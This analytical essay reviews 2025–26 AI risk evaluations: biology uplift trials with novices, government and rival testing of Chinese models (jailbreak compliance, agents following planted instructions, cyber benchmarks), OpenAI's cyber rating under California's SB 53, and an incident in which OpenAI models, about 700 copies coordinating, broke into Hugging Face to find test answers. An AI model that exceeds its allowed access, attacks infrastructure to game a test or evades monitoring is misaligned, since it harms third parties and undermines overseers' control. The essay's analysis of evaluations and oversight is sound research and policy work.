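Only nine people completed the core tasks, and two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. The best estimate is that models multiplied a novice's chance of success by 0.79, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

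The trial had low statistical power, which is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues had planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than they expected. If models really doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. By the standard formula, a 90% chance would require about 440 people in each group.

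A null result from such a trial can't exclude a real and worrying effect, but it can exclude some predictions. Before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group would succeed. If the true rate with models were 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be less than one in a million, so the forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed with a model. They may still have been right about the relative gain, because 27% is 2.25 times 12%, and that ratio is within the trial's interval.

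Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The estimated probability of any improvement was about 85%. They devised this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Their estimate is still the best available for models of mid-2025, and it suggests a modest benefit.

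METR, whose researcher was a senior author of the trial, reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the results. That was reasonable for people who had expected a large effect. The trial doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to activate its safeguards for Opus 4, one of the models the participants used. Anthropic had to decide nine months before the results appeared, and the results don't rule out a doubling.

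Five people in the internet group, with almost no experience, completed all the core tasks in eight weeks without any AI. This gives later trials a baseline that researchers previously could only guess. However, these five had a ready-made laboratory and did not have to buy materials or join the tasks into one procedure.

### Rules fixed before the results

Hong and colleagues took precautions that could have prevented the quarrel over OpenAI's study. They pre-registered the trial: before it began, they filed a dated record of what they would measure and which result would count as the main one. They chose completion of all three core tasks, so they could not later make the cell task the main result because the models looked best there. The forecasts also stopped anyone from claiming afterwards to have expected the result.

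The team also used blinded grading. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together, so the graders could not favour either group. After the trial, the team decided that its standard for virus production was unrealistic and lowered it. It also replaced a statistical test that works poorly with so few successes. Because of the blinding, the team did not know which group these changes would help, so critics had less reason to suspect them.

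Independent adjudication gives disputed decisions to people outside the research team. A committee of three, who did not know which group anyone was in, decided which participants had attended enough sessions to count as completing the trial. Their decisions affected the result for the cell task. Its P value was 0.059 among all 153 participants, just short of significance, but 0.025 among the 128 who had attended regularly. The earlier argument about corrections could also have come up again, because Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four tasks separately. A Bonferroni correction would have required a P value of 0.0125, and neither figure is that low. None of this could change the main result, because they had committed to judging it on all participants and on the core tasks together.

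The committee was not entirely independent, because one member had also helped with the trial. The funding created larger conflicts of interest. The money came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, and from two philanthropic organisations, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, and staff at six AI companies helped with design or operations. The researchers declared no competing interests and wrote that funders had no authority over the design. A finding of little uplift suits the companies, but pre-registration and blinding left researchers who sympathised with them few opportunities to bias the result.

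### Novices working at a computer

Zhang and colleagues published very different results in the same month. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems that people can do at a computer, including exam questions, virology troubleshooting and programming tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had also taken. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting hazardous information despite the models' safeguards.

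The sample was smaller than the number of questions suggests. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, with scientific training and programming experience, did the longer tasks, usually one each. As in the laboratory trial, participants knew when they had a model, which may have affected their effort. The comparison with experts is also less reliable than the comparison between novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

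Researchers at Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, ran the study with colleagues at SecureBio, which made the virology test. Both organisations benefit if people take such tests seriously. Still, an effect this large is hard to dismiss, and it is consistent with the high scores that models get on their own. The models alone often outscored the novices using them, so many participants would have scored higher by copying the model's answers.

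The two findings are compatible because the computer study required only a correct answer, while participants in the laboratory also had to keep the cells alive.

Participants in the computer study also received questions that specialists had written in the right technical terms, and could pass them straight to a model. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, work out what to ask and judge whether the reply makes sense. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often couldn't do this, and that four hours of training in using the models was too little. For example, 40% of the model group never gave a model a picture of their work.

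Time may also explain some of the difference. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of people with only the internet can find a correct procedure in one afternoon, compared with 80% of people with a model, a fourfold gain. After eight weeks, perhaps 80% of the internet group and 95% of the model group have found it, so the gain has shrunk to about 1.2-fold, even without accounting for manual skill. The trial has signs of the same pattern. People with models placed their first orders for materials sooner than people without, but they were no more likely to order the right materials.

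### What the transcripts showed

Readers disagreed about why the trial produced a null result. Some took it as proof that the need for tacit knowledge protects the public, since the models could explain the work but not do it. On that view, better models would make little difference. Others thought the models of mid-2025 had simply given poor advice, in which case the result would not be reassuring for long.

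The success rates could not settle this, but Active Site had also kept the participants' laboratory notebooks and their chats with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presents an analysis of these records by SecureBio and RAND. It focuses on the DNA task, where the model group had done slightly worse than the internet group. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. This part needs no manual skill, so a good model should be able to help with it.

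In the original data, 60 people in the model group had ordered materials and 56 of them had ordered the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. The success rate of about 21% among people who seemed to know what to do suggested that the rest lacked the practical skill. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks for what each person had used in their last attempt, and found that 27 had used the wrong pieces and another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method. Of the 60, that left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did.

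So about half of the people who ordered materials made wrong choices before manual skill could matter, and the chats showed that the models had often given incorrect advice. The 41% is a generous estimate of manual success, because those who chose wrongly might have failed at the practical work too, and those who chose well may have been more careful in general. Practical skill was also a barrier, since 17 people made the right choices and still failed. Measuring how much the bad advice reduced success would also require the same count for the internet group, whose members could make the same mistakes without a model.

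Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the 2025 models made, and that they respond much better to badly worded questions. The better handling of badly worded questions may matter more for novices, who often don't know how to word a question well. Rodriguez and colleagues expect future trials to find more uplift. Their evidence shows that the advice has improved, but another trial is needed to measure how much further novices get with it.

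SecureBio already had a public position on the question. Nine days before the reanalysis, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argued that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak protection against misuse, and Mak worked on both pieces. Two of the four people behind the reanalysis had also given the trial team help or comments. But the reanalysis's central finding is a count of what participants wrote in their notebooks more than a year earlier, and a sceptic with access to the notebooks could repeat it, whereas nobody outside Anthropic could do the same with its espionage logs.

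With these records, the two camps can move from a general argument about tacit knowledge to the question of how many people failed at each step and why. Both could now predict what the next group of novices will get wrong, and they could even design the trial together as an adversarial collaboration.

### Newer models and new weapons

Trials are slow compared with the pace of model releases. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. METR thinks cost is a smaller obstacle than finding good staff. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions, and adding another model to a trial is cheap once the participants are in place. METR proposes running a large trial about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests that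 developers run on every model can be trusted.

Under this scheme, a developer might release a model and learn months later that its safeguards were too weak. METR considers that tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can still tighten the safeguards. The scheme would not work for a model with public weights.

Novice trials also don't measure the danger that models could help experts design weapons that don't yet exist. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which covers such novel weapons. It was already treating an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which covers known weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that tests of this kind would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

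The studies of novices offer little evidence about whether models help people develop novel threats, because OpenAI left such threats out of its 2024 experiment and Active Site's participants followed established procedures. METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit, the work may be hazardous, and researchers can't write a marking scheme for a discovery that hasn't been made yet. It wants researchers to start piloting such trials now.

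## Rivals and governments testing each other's models

Several of the novice studies came from AI developers or groups that work with them, who may prefer to find little danger, whereas a competitor may prefer to find a lot. In February 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had done worse than almost any other on Anthropic's test of bioweapons information. The US government has since published several unflattering evaluations of Chinese models.

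A tester who stands to gain from a model's failure may claim that the model is unsafe because it helps with harmful requests, or that it is weak because it fails hard tasks. A few transcripts can prove that a model helps with harmful requests. But proving that a model is weak requires showing that it can't do the tasks even at its best, and a tester who wants it to fail has little reason to bring out its best performance.

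### What Amodei said about DeepSeek

In a ChinaTalk podcast interview, published as Schneider's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (2025), Amodei said that Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about bioweapons that people can't easily find on Google or in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model was "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing such information. He did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", but said they might be within a year or so.

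The complaint was mainly about safeguards. A model that never refuses can still give wrong answers, so the remark did not show that DeepSeek's model knew more about bioweapons than Claude. All Global News' *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek's Bioweapons Data Safety Test Performance* notes that Amodei did not say which DeepSeek model Anthropic tested or how. Neither company answered questions from the news site TechCrunch.

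Other evidence supports what he said about refusals. Researchers at Cisco reported around the same time that DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of the harmful prompts in their test, though the test did not cover bioweapons. But nobody outside Anthropic could check whether the model's biological answers were accurate or hard to find elsewhere.

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei used the same interview to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. However, he based that argument on how strong DeepSeek's models might become, and it barely depended on the bioweapons result. Anthropic could easily have supported the bioweapons claim by naming the model version and reporting the number of questions, the share the model answered, and experts' ratings of the answers. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, so if Anthropic tested R1, a government laboratory could have put the same questions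 to an identical copy.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks.

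CAISI's findings on safeguards were more dramatic. When testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting past refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Software agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker to divert them from their task. The jailbreak result fits Amodei's remark about missing blocks, although CAISI did not report in its summary how useful the answers were.

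In December CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It called the model the most capable from China at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In CAISI's results, the gap between the two models varied by hacking test. They tied at 40.0% on Cybench, but on CVE-Bench Kimi scored 50.5% and DeepSeek 36.7%. GPT-5 scored 73.5% on Cybench and 65.6% on CVE-Bench.

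The politics around these evaluations give reason for suspicion. President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the September announcement described the exercise as "American vs. adversary AI". In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A lower score on a coding test doesn't show that a product is dangerous, and if the worry is hacking ability, a weaker model is safer. The announcement also put capability, cost, censorship and download counts under one heading, so a reader could easily take a finding about any of them as evidence of danger.

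But CAISI has also published results that favored DeepSeek. In September 2025 it wrote that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable US ones. When it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it found the new model cheaper than its closest US equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven tests. An agency that only wanted to discourage Americans from using DeepSeek would have had little reason to publish the second finding.

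### How many months behind

DeepSeek conceded that V4 trailed the leading models by three to six months, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months, because V4 performed like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. CAISI also calculated that DeepSeek's published benchmark scores implied a lag of only about two months, less than DeepSeek itself conceded.

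CAISI's estimate uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task. The probability that a model solves a task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best US model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI finds the lag in months by checking when US models reached V4's level.

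The result depends heavily on the tests that go in:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
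| Three mathematics contests, average | 96% | 94% | 98% |

Opus 4.6 was about two months old when DeepSeek released V4. On the first three tests in the table, which DeepSeek's report did not include, V4 averages 41% and Opus 4.6 averages 56%. DeepSeek appears to have caught up only on GPQA-Diamond and the three mathematics contests, where V4 averages 95% and Opus 4.6 averages 93%. The contests are close to saturated, and developers may also have tuned their models for well-known public tests.

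That doesn't make eight months the true figure. CAISI gave five subjects equal weight, so hacking made up a fifth of the estimate. The hacking result came from one benchmark, and CAISI ran V4 on only a sample of its tasks. CAISI also limited each attempt to about a million tokens, while AISI saw hacking results still improving at far larger budgets. Equal token limits are fair in one sense, but a user of a cheap model can buy more tokens for the same money. CAISI says it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, which counters the charge that it picked tests DeepSeek would fail. But it did not publish the PortBench questions, so DeepSeek could not rerun that test.

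A model's lag in hacking can differ from its overall lag, so anyone worried about hacking should measure it separately. CAISI (2026) did so for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Overall the model resembled GPT-5.2, which was six months old, but in hacking it resembled Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that the British institute AISI also placed GLM-5.2 closest to Opus 4.6 on 70 narrow hacking tests of its own, and placed V4 Pro between GPT-5 and the November 2025 model Opus 4.5. AISI put the general lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer on AISI's simulated networks, where a model has to keep an attack going over many steps.

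### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 the two governments jointly tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, before its weights were public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best US models. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In the simulated attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

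Shen (2026) pointed out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the assessment did not name the US models that averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3. Without the names, outsiders can't repeat the comparison. Some users also objected that Kimi K3 uses many tokens, so a limit of 100 million per attempt could stop it while it was still making progress. A larger limit might not narrow the gap, because other models also do better with more tokens, but it could raise Kimi K3's success rate above one completed attempt in ten.

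The testers switched off the US models' safeguards but left Kimi K3's on, because they did not stop it from attempting the attacks. This is the right way to compare capabilities, but it is a poor guide to the capabilities a criminal can get, because the public versions of the US models have their safeguards on. CAISI notes in its full assessment of GLM-5.2 that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

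Moonshot planned to release the weights within days, so others could test the model without the company's permission. The security firm Irregular ran its own copy. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found Kimi K3 much more reliable in long attacks than GLM-5.2, which had not solved any challenge in one of the firm's test suites. Kimi K3 had no verified successes on a harder set called FrontierCyber. Irregular used different tasks from the governments but ranked the models in the same order.

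### Moonshot's claim to have trimmed a model's hacking ability

On 23 October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. The company had noticed that hacking ability rose steadily with further training. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. Moonshot's aim, quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

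Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes Moonshot's private test. The model gets a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has three attempts to take control despite the usual defences. A version trained without the removal of hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that Kimi K3 solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

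These four scores exactly match a test of 21 tasks with 19, 17, 7 and 18 solved. If the test was that small, the model solved two fewer tasks after the data was removed. A drop at least that large would happen by chance about a third of the time even if the removal had no effect. A test with two or three times as many tasks could give the same percentages and would be somewhat better evidence, but either way the drop was small compared with the rise from 33.3% to 81%.

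Moonshot had reasons to advertise restraint. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and a week before the announcement China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. The claim also let the company tell customers that its model was very capable. But Moonshot published a number that makes its safety measure look weak, which it could have left out if it wanted only publicity.

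Outsiders have since tested the released model. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones, though neither completed the hardest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reported that AISI gave both models the same tools, turned off Mythos 5's safeguards, and used Kimi through Moonshot's online service rather than running it from the weights. A successful run with Kimi cost about $42.

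AISI's result is consistent with Moonshot's stated aim, because Anthropic had stronger models than Mythos 5 by then. But the "absolute frontier" includes closed models, whose developers can refuse requests and ban users. Kimi K3.1 Pro advanced the frontier among models that anyone can download and modify, at least on these networks.

AISI did not test whether removing the data worked. That test would require the version that scored 90.5%, and Moonshot released only the other one. Because the released model's weights are public, researchers could train it on ordinary hacking exercises and measure how much computing it takes to restore the lost ability. This result may matter more to defenders. If a few hundred dollars' worth of computing is enough, the removal gives little protection. Only groups with a lot of specialised hardware could run this experiment, because the model is a version of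 Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

### Testing by consent

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, which a rival could not have arranged for a closed model without the developer's permission.

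Each company reported some strengths in the other's models. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, though GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following developers' rules. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more mistakes.

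The exercise provided little evidence about dangerous capabilities, because most of the tests measured behaviour, such as flattery, deception and willingness to help with misuse, rather than skill at hacking or biology. Each company chose its own tests, and both warned that they knew their own models better and that exact comparisons would be unfair. Both had released newer models by the time they published the results. Each company also had a reason to be polite about the other's models, because the other could decline to take part again.

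Governments also need the developer's consent to test closed models. In April 2026, after six hours of expert work, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning one that works on all kinds of forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer reported that AISI could not properly test the final version before release. Testing a model whose weights are public, such as one from Moonshot or DeepSeek, requires no permission from the developer.

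### When a rival's result deserves weight

An accuser who profits from an accusation may still be right, as short sellers sometimes are about flaws in a company's products. A rival that claims a model will do something harmful should publish the exact version, the prompts and enough of the output for others to reproduce the result. It should send hazardous details to a government laboratory instead. If others can reproduce the result, the rival's motives hardly matter. Because the code for AISLE's tests of small models was public, a reader was able to expose the missing control. Amodei's statement came with none of this evidence, so readers had good reason to believe the part that Cisco's and CAISI's tests corroborated and to suspend judgement on the rest.

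When a rival claims that a model is weak, open weights and published questions are not enough, because readers also need to know that the tester tried hard. The developer is the best source of advice on that, so a tester could send it the draft results and transcripts two weeks before publication, correct any errors, and print its reply without giving it a veto. CAISI partly made up for the lack of such a reply by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, to rule out a faulty setup. But GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, and a setup that handles single questions well can still fail on hacking tasks that run for hours.

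A repeat test by someone with less at stake is more convincing than any assurance from the original tester. CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 became much more credible once AISI had reached a similar one using different tasks. But Britain is a close US ally, so a laboratory in a third country would persuade more people in China. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot could give AISI or another outside laboratory confidential access to the version trained with the removed data left in. The laboratory could then run both versions on a few hundred tasks that Moonshot had never seen.

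## OpenAI's "High" cyber rating and California's safety law

Two sides can agree on a model's rating and still disagree about what the rating obliges its developer to do. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and said it was the first model it was treating as "High" for cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that a High rating required. If so, OpenAI may also have broken SB 53, a California law that had been in force for five weeks.

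OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex a High rating as a precaution. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the model had passed all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, which was necessary for a High rating but did not prove that the model deserved one. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. OpenAI tested consistency by running each of 34 tasks three times, and the older model scored 87% and the newer one 90%. The difference is about three runs in 102, so a very small improvement may have triggered a set of duties.

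### Two readings of the framework

OpenAI lists those duties in a table in its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For a model with High cyber ability, one entry requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The safeguards are meant to keep the model from deceiving the OpenAI staff who use it or sabotaging their work.

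The Midas Project read the entry literally, to mean that a High rating triggers the safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the table, but in a neighbouring column that describes the risk. OpenAI admitted that its wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify future versions. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said of the wording that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

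The text partly supports OpenAI. OpenAI labelled the safeguards "risk-specific" guidelines, and its procedure is to work out how a risk could arise in a particular deployment and then choose safeguards against it. Under that procedure, a model without autonomy doesn't need the safeguards if the risk depends on autonomy.

But two other passages in the framework support the Midas Project's reading. A separate table already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any category. On OpenAI's reading, the cybersecurity entry would add almost nothing to that rule. The framework also lists lack of autonomy as one of the claims a developer can make to argue that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. A developer that believes its model lacks autonomy should therefore apparently defend that belief in the report,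 but OpenAI treated the belief as a reason it didn't need a report. OpenAI also conceded that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for such a report.

According to Nolan, the Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. This complaint is fair, because OpenAI published its interpretation in the same document that announced the model, at a point when the stricter reading would have delayed the release.

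### A condition that OpenAI could not measure

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to determine whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, the set of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on these substitutes and that internal experts had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

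OpenAI applied two different burdens of proof. It treated the model as High for hacking because it could not rule that level out, but it treated the model as lacking autonomy because its tests had not shown any. These positions are hard to reconcile because OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model could automate a cyberattack from start to finish, and the framework's example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack without human direction. The system card also reports that CAISI saw the model still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens. CAISI's experts were working with the model, so this doesn't prove autonomy, but it makes OpenAI's confidence harder to justify.

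Under the framework, an internal group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's top management accepts or rejects. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. OpenAI therefore wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the substitute tests and judged the results. A cautious default would have limited its discretion, but the framework has none for long-range autonomy. It does have one for models that deliberately underperform on tests, where OpenAI must either overcome the problem or assume the upper end of what the model might do.

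### What SB 53 requires and what it leaves out

SB 53 turned this argument over a company's own rules into a legal one. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to AI developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. They must also follow the framework and avoid misleading statements about whether they do. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

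The law requires a company to follow its own framework but appoints nobody to rule on a model's capabilities. No official has to test a model, confirm its rating or interpret the framework before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. If the attorney general sued over GPT-5.3-Codex, a judge would have to decide what OpenAI's table meant, and perhaps whether the model had an ability that OpenAI could not measure.

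The law also gives companies a reason to keep their plans vague, because specific promises are easier to break. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

In February the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. A week later Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was setting up a programme to hold AI companies to account, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). But he does not appear to have announced any action on the Midas Project's complaint before July, when a more serious incident drew his attention to OpenAI.

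### What the Hugging Face intrusion showed

In that incident, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a hacking test. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, played a smaller part.

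The evidence for these abilities is unusually good. Hugging Face independently detected the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI traced it to its own models. The models found previously unknown flaws in real systems without seeing the source code, and kept working for days without human direction. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the hacking skills AISI had measured on practice networks also work on real ones.

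The conditions were unusual, though. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and told them to attempt advanced hacking. Many copies of the models also found a way to share their discoveries, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. One copy working alone might have achieved much less. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. This change in propensity doesn't weaken the evidence of ability. The models also showed poor judgement. Many already had the answer they needed but continued the attack because they misunderstood how OpenAI would mark it.

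Newer models carried out the intrusion, so it did not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February. It did show why safeguards against misalignment matter inside a company. OpenAI had been monitoring the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most internal programming work, but not in these tests. It found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems, but staff would still have had to act on the alert. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a different security tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that staff decided the test did not need to stop.

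### Whether the models had crossed a red line

OpenAI's framework has a level above High, called Critical. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

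*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several experts said the intrusion seemed to meet this definition. Johnston thought a plain reading supported this view, because the model had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. He acknowledged that the words "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. The other route to Critical doesn't contain those words, but it requires a "novel" strategy and a "hardened" target, and the framework doesn't specify how strong Hugging Face's defences had to be to count as hardened. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this incident did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

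OpenAI did not answer the question directly. It said a review was under way, shut down the research model and restricted access to it. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in a different model, Astra. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release, and said its largest planned run was still on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security. These measures fell short of the halt prescribed for a Critical model, but OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was one.

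OpenAI reached that conclusion on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and released the model two days later with stronger protections. The framework allows this if the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI again decides whether they are. It does not appear to have published a rating for the research model that did most of the hacking.

### Why California's reporting rule did not apply

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Jonathan Snow, an official at that office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold".

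*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. Three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to mass deaths or enormous damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and only if the incident demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

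KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them, because OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking skill, not deception of OpenAI. They thought catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to satisfy, and they were also unsure about deception because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the models had tried to hide their actions.

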